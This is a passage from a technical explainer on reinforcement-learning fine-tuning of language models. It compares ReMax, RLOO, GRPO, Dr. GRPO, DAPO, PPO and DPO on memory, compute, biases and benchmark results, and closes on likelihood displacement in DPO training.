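An earlier method, *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), needs only two responses. It samples one at random and generates the other greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. The advantage is the sampled response's reward minus the greedy one's, so if they score 1.2 and 0.9, the advantage is 0.3. The policy trains only on the sampled response.

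### Memory saved and sampling time added

By the earlier byte count, a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward and reference models of the same size needs 112 + 14 + 14 = 140 GB, 44% less than PPO's 252 GB. This is close to what Li, Xu and colleagues measured when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and found that the value model and its training data took up 46% of GPU memory.

Training on tasks with verifiable rewards can use even less memory because it needs no reward model. Many projects also drop the KL penalty, and with it the reference model, which leaves only the policy, at 112 GB. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) justifies dropping the penalty by arguing that an answer checker, unlike a reward model, remains as accurate when the policy moves away from its starting point.

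The time saved is less certain. By the earlier count of operations, PPO uses at least 18 units per response, and removing the value model lowers this to 12, but none of that reduction comes from generation, the slowest part. In the OpenRLHF timings for a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took 263 of 471 seconds. If dropping the value model halved the time for everything else, the total would fall to 367 seconds, a 22% reduction. If drawing even two responses per prompt instead of one doubled the generation time, it would use up that saving.

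In practice it would grow by less than a factor of two, because a GPU can generate several responses together while loading the weights only once per token. A developer can also keep the total number of responses fixed and use fewer prompts. For example, a batch of 512 responses can cover 128 prompts with four responses each instead of 512 prompts with one each.

ReMax generates two responses for each one it trains on, but it ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO on Llama 2 7B. Part of the speedup probably comes from using less memory, because PPO fit on the 80 GB GPUs only with optimizer data moved off them, which slows training.

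### RLOO against PPO, DPO and RAFT

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summarization with Pythia 6.9B, and on the HH dataset with Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with reference summaries or the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives win rates in percent. "REINFORCE" uses the average of all rewards seen so far as its baseline, and k is the number of responses per prompt.

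| Method | Summaries, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO had the highest win rate in every column, and even REINFORCE, with its crude baseline, beat PPO. However, the PPO runs look weak. On the HH dataset, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote an average of only 16.5 tokens per response, against 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Such short replies would explain much of the 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO. The researchers also tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but only two for PPO. The summarization result, where RLOO led by ten points, probably better reflects the difference between the algorithms.

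The comparison with RAFT is closer. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so RLOO's leads at k = 4 on the HH dataset could be chance. The advantage is clearer with fewer samples. Averaged over the three columns, RLOO won 61.3% with two responses per prompt and RAFT won 59.5% with four. RLOO also learns from the responses that RAFT discards. With two responses, its loss becomes

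( (R_+ − R_−) / 2 ) · ( −log π(y_+|x) + log π(y_−|x) ),

where y_+ is the response with the higher reward. RLOO therefore treats them as a preference pair, weighted by the difference in reward. If the rewards are nearly equal, the pair hardly changes the model, while RAFT would train on the winner at full strength.

This may also explain why RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's when Ahmadian and colleagues added large random errors to the rewards. A stronger KL penalty also hurt RAFT more, and RAFT still ended up further from the reference model than RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test for over-optimization or check GPT-4's verdicts against human judges. Their ranking may not hold for other tasks, since RAFT nearly matched PPO in the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues.

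### How GRPO spread

*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, with about 144,000 mathematics questions, a learned reward model and 64 responses per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers dropped the value model because it is usually about as large as the policy, and because it is hard to train to make accurate predictions at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one.

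The Chinese company DeepSeek then used GRPO in training its general models DeepSeek-V2 and V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits the method with bringing V3 closer to human preferences and improving its benchmark scores.

GRPO became widely known in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its companion R1-Zero skipped SFT between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its responses grew longer as its accuracy rose. That run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of 5.3 million responses. Many groups then tried to reproduce the run. According to *S3AC* (2026), methods without a value model are widely used in reasoning training, including for 2026 models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi.

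### Biases in GRPO and their corrections

GRPO's averages and divisions change what the policy learns in ways its designers did not intend. Liu and colleagues identified two such biases.

One bias in GRPO comes from dividing each response's loss by its number of tokens. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, a 100-token response receives a penalty of 0.01 per token and a 1,000-token response only 0.001. Likewise, short correct responses are reinforced more per token than long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this bias explains part of the growth in response length that others had taken as a sign of better reasoning. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including OpenRLHF, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

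The other bias concerns difficulty and comes from the standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight responses.

| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Advantages before division | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | ±0.50 | ±1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | +0.13 and −0.88 | +0.38 and −2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages in the evenly split group and triples them in the 7–1 group. The absolute advantages then add up to 8 in the even group and 5.3 in the 7–1 group, so division raises the 7–1 group's weight from 44% to 66% of the even group's. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes GRPO as giving the most weight to questions that are almost decided, which overstates the bias for the group as a whole.

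*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an exact account of the difficulty bias. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize 2·arcsin(√p) in large groups, where plain reinforcement learning would maximize p. The slope is 1 / √(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. A gain of one percentage point therefore counts about five times as much on a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time as on one it answers correctly half the time. Some developers might want that emphasis, but it differs from the goal of raising average accuracy.

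Dr. GRPO, a correction proposed by Liu and colleagues, removes both divisions. The remaining advantage, R_i minus the group mean, equals RLOO's advantage multiplied by (G − 1) / G, so the corrected method is largely RLOO with clipping. In their test on Qwen2.5 1.5B, both versions improved the reward, but ordinary GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the improvement had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Shorter responses also take less time to generate. In a separate run, Dr. GRPO trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs (216 GPU-hours) and reached 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. However, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction makes the gradients noisier.

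DAPO, another 2025 variant, discards groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong, because every advantage in them is zero. Such groups are often produced by questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. With eight responses per question, they occur 43% of the time if the model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 92% of the time if it answers correctly 1% of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO for its mathematics training, states the rule as a constraint that each group must contain at least one correct and one incorrect response. Filtering makes the updates more informative, but the model has already spent time generating the discarded responses. DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so that a token counts equally in long and short responses, and allows larger increases in token probability before clipping.

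A smaller bias remains because each response's own reward is part of the group's mean and standard deviation. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, apart from overall scale, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/G, so larger groups reduce it but require more sampling.

### When a value model still helps

GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same advantage, whichever part earned the reward. If a solution contains 2,000 tokens of correct reasoning and then an arithmetic error, the correct tokens receive the same negative advantage as the error. A good value model would predict a high reward until the error and a low one after it, so the penalty would fall on the error. This limitation matters little for the replies in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, which averaged around 60 tokens, but much more for long reasoning and for agents that take many actions. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of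 RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from standard reinforcement learning that group averages generally cannot replace a value model for assigning credit within a response.

A value model also makes it possible to learn from one response per prompt. With only one response, the group mean equals that response's reward, so GRPO's advantage is always zero. *S3AC*, which trains with a value model, tested this setting with a 35-billion-parameter model. Its method maintained its performance, while the methods without a value model improved at first and then declined.

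The value model has to be accurate, but long responses make it hard to train. *S3AC* finds that the starting policy produces few long, correct responses to learn from, and that the value model's untrained output layer can dominate the early gradients. The paper's remedy includes training the value model before the policy starts to change. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also used such pretraining, together with λ = 1 for the value model, but found this insufficient. It proposes a value model that reasons in text before giving its prediction, which presumably adds generation time. Even a well-trained value model can fall behind as the policy changes, which *GRPO-λ* (2025) calls drift.

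A value model may still be useful after training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes one from a finished PPO run on mathematics, freezes it and continues training with its predictions as the only reward. The value model then replaces the answer checker, which a group average could not do.

These arguments mostly concern reasoning. For short replies scored by a reward model, the case for dropping the value model remains stronger.

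### Sharing weights and training adapters

The argument that the value model takes too much memory applies only to full fine-tuning. Hydra-PPO, the shared-weight version of PPO from Santacroce and colleagues, keeps the value model with almost no extra memory. It starts from a single model with two output layers, one for text and one for scores. This model is trained on preference pairs with a combined SFT and reward-model loss. In a "joined" version, the policy and the value model share one set of LoRA matrices instead of having one each.

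The table gives results for Llama 7B. The win rate is an average over four datasets against the other methods in the study, with GPT-4 as the judge. SFT scored 48.6%.

| Method | Model data per GPU | Samples at once | Seconds per sample | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with LoRA | 53.2 GB | 1 | 18.75 | 50.7% |
| Hydra-PPO, joined | 14.3 GB | 4 | 5.01 | 46.5% |
| Hydra-PPO | 15.9 GB | 4 | 6.47 | 55.5% |

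Giving the value model its own matrices used only 1.6 GB more memory, and without them the result was worse than SFT. Hydra-PPO also cut the time per sample by 65%, because the memory it freed let the GPU process four samples at once.

LoRA also works with RLOO and GRPO without changing their objectives. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared it with full fine-tuning on mathematics problems, using a policy gradient with a group-average baseline. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each method, and the best rate for LoRA was about ten times as high as for full fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the smallest possible size for its matrices. Experiments with Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder dataset gave similar results.

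Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per response. About 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. By the same reasoning, the lab predicts that a small adapter could hold the reward information from the 5.3 million responses in R1-Zero's training, but it did not test this.

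At 16 bytes per trained parameter, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB. A rank-1 LoRA adapter and its optimizer data need about 0.05 GB, on top of 16 GB for the frozen model. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's. The saving comes from not computing gradients for the frozen weights, so it applies to updates but not to generation.

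*Structure Over Scale*, a study of LoRA with GRPO, found that raising the adapter's rank, and so its size, beyond a threshold made the policy collapse at moderate batch sizes, and that training could not recover it.

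## How DPO and PPO compare in controlled experiments

By early 2024, DPO had many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and PPO. Two studies that year trained the same models on the same data with both methods to find out why. The models they used are now old, and later experiments suggest that much of the difference they found came from fresh samples rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

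### A response missing from the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) considers a prompt with three possible responses and a dataset with one comparison, in which a person preferred the first response to the second.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One solution for DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
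| The solution for PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy gives the first two responses probabilities of a and b, its DPO loss is log( 1 + (b/a)^β ). The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not, even if the policy almost always writes the third response, which no one has judged. PPO cannot learn such a policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never writes.

Xu and colleagues use the example to prove more generally that any policy PPO could find with a reward model fitted to the data also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss. DPO can therefore make every mistake that PPO makes by exploiting its reward model, as well as others.

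The zero in the reference model's row is an extreme assumption, since a real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. The zero also breaks the condition under which Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can represent any preferences a reward model could. But the earlier example with responses A, B and C shows a milder form of the same problem without any zeros.

The proof also identifies which policies minimize the loss but doesn't show which one training will find. To check what training finds, the researchers trained small neural networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some responses outside the dataset, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

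### Safety, dialogue and code

For a realistic test, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 response pairs with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Two evaluation models not used in training scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model the dataset's developers released.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
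| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after more SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds on newly generated responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Much of DPO's initial deficit arose because the SFT model had been trained on a different dataset, so the responses in SafeRLHF were unlike its own. Extra SFT on SafeRLHF made the DPO model safer, and so did having the model write new responses for a reward model to label. After four rounds of writing and labeling responses, the DPO model was as safe as the PPO model but still much less helpful.

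The gap was smaller in ordinary dialogue. On the HH dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons with DPO and DPO's in 30%, with ties in the rest. PPO's lead shrank to 36% versus 28% when DPO was trained with new responses. RRHF did worst of the methods tested, with an average reward slightly below the SFT model's.

PPO had its clearest advantage on programming problems, where test cases supplied the feedback, so no reward model was needed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Code Llama 34B. The model had five attempts at each APPS problem. For each CodeContests problem, it wrote 1,000 programs, checked them against the public tests and submitted ten.

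| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | – | – | 0.0% |
| DPO on newly generated programs | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model produced many meaningless code fragments. PPO's advantage depended on model size. With Code Llama 7B, the PPO model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the SFT model's 30.0%.

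The result depended even more on how the researchers set up PPO. Their plain version, with 64 responses per batch, solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems with the 34-billion-parameter model, less than half as many as before training. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%. A study that used the plain version would have found that DPO did far better, which may explain some of DPO's early success against PPO.

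### Changing the data and changing the algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of algorithm matters compared with the choice of data. The experiments started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained with SFT, which averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

Training with DPO on 14 preference datasets produced average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, and three of the datasets made the model worse. The best was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates each response separately on several qualities. The source of the responses seemed to matter less than the ratings. On subsets of 10,000 pairs, responses from strong, mid-level and weak models led to averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

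The researchers then ran PPO on five of the datasets, with a reward model trained on the same pairs that DPO used.

| Dataset | Average with DPO | Average with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, while switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback improved DPO by 6.3 points. A developer with a poor dataset would therefore gain much more from better data than from replacing DPO with PPO.

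The gap between PPO and DPO was larger on some skills than on average. PPO did better by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but worse by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was very slightly less safe.

Ivison and colleagues report that the overall difference between DPO and PPO is statistically significant. However, they give two averages for the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback, 62.2 and 61.7, so two PPO runs may differ by nearly as much as PPO and DPO do.

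The improvement took a lot of computing. On UltraFeedback, PPO ran for three days on a pod of 256 TPUs (Google's AI chips), and the reward model took roughly another ten hours. Together, these took about nine times as long as DPO, which ran for nine hours on a pod of the same size or half that size. Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

The researchers shortened PPO training by generating 512 responses at once instead of 64 and then making eight updates with them. This cut one run from 60 hours to 12, but the average fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. The drop is within the normal variation between runs, but it suggests that PPO's small lead depended on samples from the latest version of the model.

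A larger reward model made less difference than one might expect. When it had 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, best-of-16 sampling improved on the SFT model by 10.3 points instead of 5.8. PPO's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better school mathematics. With Llama 3 8B, DPO reached 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the large reward model. (One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better on Llama 3, but its results show the opposite.)

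### One loss, with stored or fresh samples

PPO differs from DPO in two ways at once, because it uses a different update and also trains on new responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separated the two by using a single loss for both kinds of training. They chose IPO, which for each pair minimizes

( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − β/2 )².

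Offline training used response pairs from a fixed dataset. In online training, the current policy generated both responses and a preference model chose the better one. That preference model was trained on the same dataset, so online training used no additional human judgments.

The experiments covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. To compare policies fairly, the researchers measured each one's KL divergence from the SFT model and how often a stronger preference model favored its responses over a fixed baseline's. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers searched over settings for offline training and used a single fixed choice for online training. The lead was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two tasks.

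With both kinds of training, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the SFT model, then fell as the policy over-optimized. The comparison also does not equalize compute, since online training has the extra work of generating text and training a preference model.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Differences in the variety or quality of the stored responses did not convincingly explain it, and it persisted with other loss functions and larger policies. Offline training improved when the stored responses came from a model close to the starting policy, a setup that resembles the first stage of online training. RS-DPO's results with the SFT model's own responses are consistent with this finding.

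Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. The DPO loss measures how well a policy identifies the preferred response, which helps explain why a low loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to response quality in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments.

### How a reward model can help without new judgments

It is puzzling that online training helps when every label derives from the same human comparisons. Training a reward model can only lose information from those comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO end with the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards, the best policy is among those the model can represent,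 and training finds the exact optimum.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with offline and online DPO, using the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of updates for both. Offline DPO used human-labeled pairs. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same pairs picked the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the online version better. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without new human labels.

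This test is "online" only in a weak sense, because the model wrote its summaries in one batch before training on them. It shows the combined value of the model's own responses and a reward model's labels, but not the value of generating new responses at every update.

The researchers then nearly tripled the online data by adding prompts, but this barely changed the result, so the quantity of data was not the main factor. The KL constraint could not fully explain the result either, because both versions used the same one. They propose that the cause is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is often simpler than writing one.

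Judging a route through a maze, for example, only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires choosing the right direction at every point. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn the rule from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies.

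Two results support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at selecting among sampled summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging was easy. An ordinary reward model also predicted held-out human choices more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, even though both were trained from the same starting model on the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. If the hypothesis is right, online training should help less on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing it.

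### Offline, semi-online and online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often DPO's training responses are refreshed and compared the results with GRPO. A copy of the model writes the responses and receives the latest weights after every s training updates. Online training sets s to 1, semi-online training updates the copy less often, and offline training never updates it.

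The study trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair had one correct and one incorrect response. For chat, a reward model picked the best and worst responses to real user prompts. The study's version of GRPO, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. The first two columns of results are accuracies in percent. The last two are scores from GPT-4o as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

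| Method | s | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
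| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO was clearly behind on every benchmark. It lacked responses from the model as it changed during training. Human labels and another model's responses cannot explain the deficit, because the starting model generated the responses and the same checker or reward model labeled them.

Once DPO had fresh responses, it performed about as well as GRPO. On MATH-500, the standard errors are more than a point, so the differences among the online and semi-online methods mean little. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored 3.9 points higher than online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but 5.1 points lower with an older version of GPT-4. For these tasks, using fresh responses mattered much more than choosing between a DPO loss and a reinforcement learning update.

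Other results are less favorable to DPO. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, DPO did badly even when trained on newly generated programs, and iterative DPO trailed PPO in the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues. Xu and colleagues sampled only five programs per problem and used a solution from the dataset when all five failed. This put text from outside the policy back into the training data, which may explain the programming result. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped prompts for which every sampled response failed. They tested only one model, with responses of at most 2,048 tokens, so their results may not apply to long reasoning.

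Online DPO training also sometimes diverged suddenly, though raising a small constant in the Adam optimizer made this less common. In mathematics, the reference model had to be refreshed along with the copy that wrote the responses. Otherwise the reward fell and the responses could shrink to almost nothing. On chat, refreshing only every 100 updates made training too unstable to use, perhaps because there were only 1,000 prompts, which the model went through every 32 updates.

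Online DPO on chat alone improved chat scores but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on chat and mathematics in one run scored 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2, so it kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics.

### Letting the reference model move

In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare online methods with one another. They argue that PPO restricts the policy twice, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the starting model π_0 and clipping keeps it close to the current policy π_t. As training moves π_t away from π_0, fewer policies are close to both.

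They replace the usual penalty with a weighted one,

β · [ α · KL( π ‖ π_0 ) + (1 − α) · KL( π ‖ π_t ) ],

where α is between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to a single KL penalty with a reference model proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α). If a response has a probability of 1% under the starting model and 4% under the current policy, and α is 0.5, the new reference gives it about 2% before normalization. The reference therefore moves part of the way with the policy.

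Ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 80.9% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts from Anthropic, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. PPO with the new penalty and clipping beat the starting model in 90.4% and ordinary PPO in 60.4%. A moving reference model also helped PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming tests and kept online DPO stable in mathematics, so the benefit does not seem specific to one loss.

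He and colleagues then drop PPO's update altogether. Their method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), samples responses from the current policy and trains on them with the SFT loss, giving each response the weight

( π_0(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^α · exp( A(x, y) / β ),

where A is the advantage. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, a response that has become twice as likely since the start of training gets a weight of 1.92 if its advantage is +1 and 0.26 if it is −1. DAR resembles RAFT, but it gives poor responses a small weight instead of discarding them. The researchers report that it outperformed both online RLHF and online preference methods. That is a claim about their own method, but it fits the other evidence that a simple loss can work well when the samples are fresh.

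### What theory says about convergence

Swamy and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need broader data than online RLHF. The proof uses the ratio π(y|x) / μ(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that a policy gives response y to prompt x, and μ(y|x) is the probability that the response appears in the dataset for that prompt. Roughly, offline methods need this ratio to stay below some limit for every policy that training might reach, while online RLHF needs this only for policies near the reference model, because its KL penalty rules out the rest.

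In Xu and colleagues' example, the third response never appears in the dataset, so the ratio is infinite for the policy that writes it 90% of the time. No real dataset could cover every possible response, so the condition serves best as a warning about responses far from the data. The condition also explains only part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a KL penalty on fresh samples improved DPO, but it still performed worse than fully online methods.

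Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) prove in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's speed of convergence depends on how the training pairs are chosen. If every response is equally likely to appear in a pair, DPO converges linearly, meaning each update reduces the error by at least a fixed proportion. With a sampler that takes account of the current policy, it converges quadratically, so the new error is at most proportional to the square of the old one. For example, an error of 0.1 takes ten updates to fall below 0.0001 if each update halves it, but two to reach 0.0001 if each update squares it.

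The proof assumes exact gradients, with no sampling noise, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. A language model meets neither assumption, since its responses share the same weights and each batch contains a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. The result also concerns the number of updates, not the time needed to generate samples. It gives a reason to choose training pairs carefully, but it does not imply that online DPO will take fewer GPU-hours.

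The experiments do not settle this either. Lanchantin and colleagues say that online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO converge similarly, but they report no training times.

### The return of sampling costs

Online DPO loses much of DPO's computational savings. With a reward model loaded, it needs as much memory as GRPO, 140 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Generating responses can also require separate hardware. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another eight for generation.

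The computation also grows. By the earlier count of operations, offline DPO uses 16 units per pair. Having the model write eight responses to each prompt and a reward model score them all adds 32 units, bringing the total to 48. GRPO would use 96 with the same eight responses, because it trains on all of them while DPO trains on only two. Training on two responses also takes less memory for activations. Counting operations understates the running time that generation adds.

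Semi-online training generates responses faster than fully online training, though it doesn't reduce the number of responses. If the weights used for generation are refreshed every 100 updates and each update uses 64 prompts, the system can generate responses to 6,400 prompts in parallel while training continues on earlier ones. Fully online training has to wait for the latest weights before generating each batch.

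Another approach is to generate responses to fewer prompts. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe DOTA, a 2026 system that selects prompts before the model responds to them. Earlier selection methods generated and scored responses to every prompt and then discarded most of the pairs, which shortened training but not generation.

DOTA selects pairs that would change the model most, measured by gradient size. A pair with a wide gap in reward may change the model little if the model already ranks it correctly by a wide margin, because DPO then gives it little weight. Computing the gradient exactly requires running both the policy and the reference model. Zhang and colleagues show that the reference model's contribution is negligible if the two models stay close, so DOTA estimates the gradient from the policy's probabilities alone.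 The estimate should become less reliable if the policy moves far from its reference.

In tests with Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B on 13 tasks, DOTA cut the total computation of online training to about a third without lowering performance. In the illustration above, the same reduction would bring online DPO from 48 units per prompt to 16, the same as offline DPO. The comparison is approximate because DOTA saves computation by using fewer prompts, and offline DPO could use fewer prompts too.

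## How DPO-style training can go wrong

Offline DPO scored below the online methods in most of those comparisons. It can also make a model less likely to produce the responses that people chose. In one experiment, two models refused fewer unsafe requests after DPO training that was meant to make them refuse more. Long training can lower quality, and responses often grow longer. PPO shares several of these problems, partly because some of them come from the preference data.

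### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, so −1 and −6 give the same loss as the +2 and −3 in the earlier worked example. But a log-ratio of −1 means the chosen response is only 0.37 times as likely as under the reference model.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training lowers the loss. Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that the two responses in a pair lose must go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

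Other researchers had blamed the problem on limited model capacity, on the SFT stage, or on training with many examples or long responses. Razin and colleagues produced it even with a single prompt and one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, then trained it with DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

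| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

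When the two tokens were opposites, the tokens that gained notably were other spellings of the chosen one, such as lowercase "yes". When the two had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained. The researchers saw similar results in models without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, or list of numbers, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. To widen the gap between the scores of "No" and "Never", DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which raises the score of every token whose vector points in that direction.

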